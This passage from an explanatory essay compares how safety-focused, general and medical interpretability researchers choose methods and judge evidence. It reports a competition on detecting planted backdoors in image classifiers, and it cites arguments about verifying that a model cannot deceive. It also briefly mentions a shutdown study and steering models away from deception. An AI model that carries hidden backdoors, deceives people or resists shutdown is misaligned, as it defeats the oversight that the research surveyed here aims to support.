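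The groups differed in their methods (see the table's last column). Two-thirds of the safety titles mention steering, probes or sparse features, compared with about a sixth of the general ones. But there are many more general posters, so they account for 10 of the 24 titles that mention these techniques, more than the safety posters do. Researchers used SAEs to control refusals, to remove concepts from image generators, to choose training data and to study a model for radiology.

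The medical posters differed more. Only the radiology poster mentions any of these techniques. Another uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to explain changes in the predictions for hospital patients. Others present models that are readable from the start. Five posters are too few to prove much, but they fit the pattern in the programmes. The clearest boundary is between people who study language models and people who work with medical data, rather than between safety and applications.

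### When a result is good enough

The two groups may still accept different evidence, though their written standards overlap a good deal. The organisers of both the 2024 mechanistic workshop and the 2025 Actionable Interpretability workshop wanted fair comparisons with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues include mechanistic faithfulness, the main concern of reverse engineering, among their proposed criteria. In their example, a researcher who claims to have found the part of a model that compares items when sorting a list should be able to intervene on that part and make two particular items swap places.

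The Interpretable AI workshop had the more exploratory standards. Under the call that Yadav circulated, submissions had to include results only "if available", and initial ideas were welcome. Workshops commonly take unfinished work, so this does not mean that supporters of readable models are less demanding.

Safety and applications do differ when a failure is rare but very harmful. Orgad and colleagues cite a competition, organised by Stephen Casper and others, that tested whether interpretability tools could help people detect backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. Using the tools, people detected the backdoors 49% of the time, significantly better than with an older kind of tool. That is progress for a researcher looking for a better method, but a safety auditor using the same tools would still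 miss about half of the backdoors.

Larger tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 300 risky requests and it handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. That may be good enough for a tool that suggests recipes. But a service with a million risky requests a year could still have thousands of failures, and an attacker would look for the requests that cause them.

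Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that alignment can't be fully established without interpretability because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. They ask whether anyone who doesn't understand how a model makes decisions could credibly say that it has no capacity to deceive. This is a good reason to doubt tests of behaviour, but it does not show that interpretability can establish alignment.

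Medical researchers can be just as demanding, as the pneumonia researchers were when they rejected the more accurate neural network. The stricter standard therefore applies wherever people have to guard against rare disasters, whether in a hospital or at an AI company, while a higher average can be enough for movie recommendations.

Access to models creates a more practical division. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that the powerful models that worry safety researchers most are often proprietary. University researchers with the same concerns as a company's safety team have to test their ideas on open models and then argue that the results carry over to the proprietary ones.

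### A different dividing line at INTERPLAY

INTERPLAY was a workshop held in Montreal on 10 October 2025 at the Conference on Language Modeling. In their call for papers, *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* (2025), posted on the Association for Computational Linguistics site, its organisers described a divide between communities that study what language models do and those that study what happens inside them, rather than between safety and applications. They wrote that these communities often work in isolation, and blamed this for the lack of robust, standard ways to use interpretability to assess how models behave in complex situations.

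The shutdown study at Google DeepMind is safety research, but because the team never looked at Gemini's activations, it belongs with studies of behaviour in the INTERPLAY organisers' classification.

Several people from the earlier workshops took part. Wiegreffe gave an invited talk, Mosbach helped moderate the round table, and Bau was on the steering committee. Mueller, who had written about the limits of causal methods, also spoke. John Hewitt of Columbia University called his talk *Interplay research is alignment research with a big bet*, a title that places the whole field within safety research.

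The papers were more mixed. The six contributed talks on the INTERPLAY workshop's schedule included ones on how post-training affects truthfulness and refusal, on finding relevant passages in long texts, and on an English grammatical construction. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan spoke about steering vectors for safety-relevant behaviour, work that ICML had also listed for its Actionable Interpretability workshop in July.

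Others divide the field differently. The attendee who described the facetious remark at the July panel titled the account *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*. On that division, a safety researcher who steers a model away from deception and an engineer who steers a chatbot towards politeness are both on the control side.
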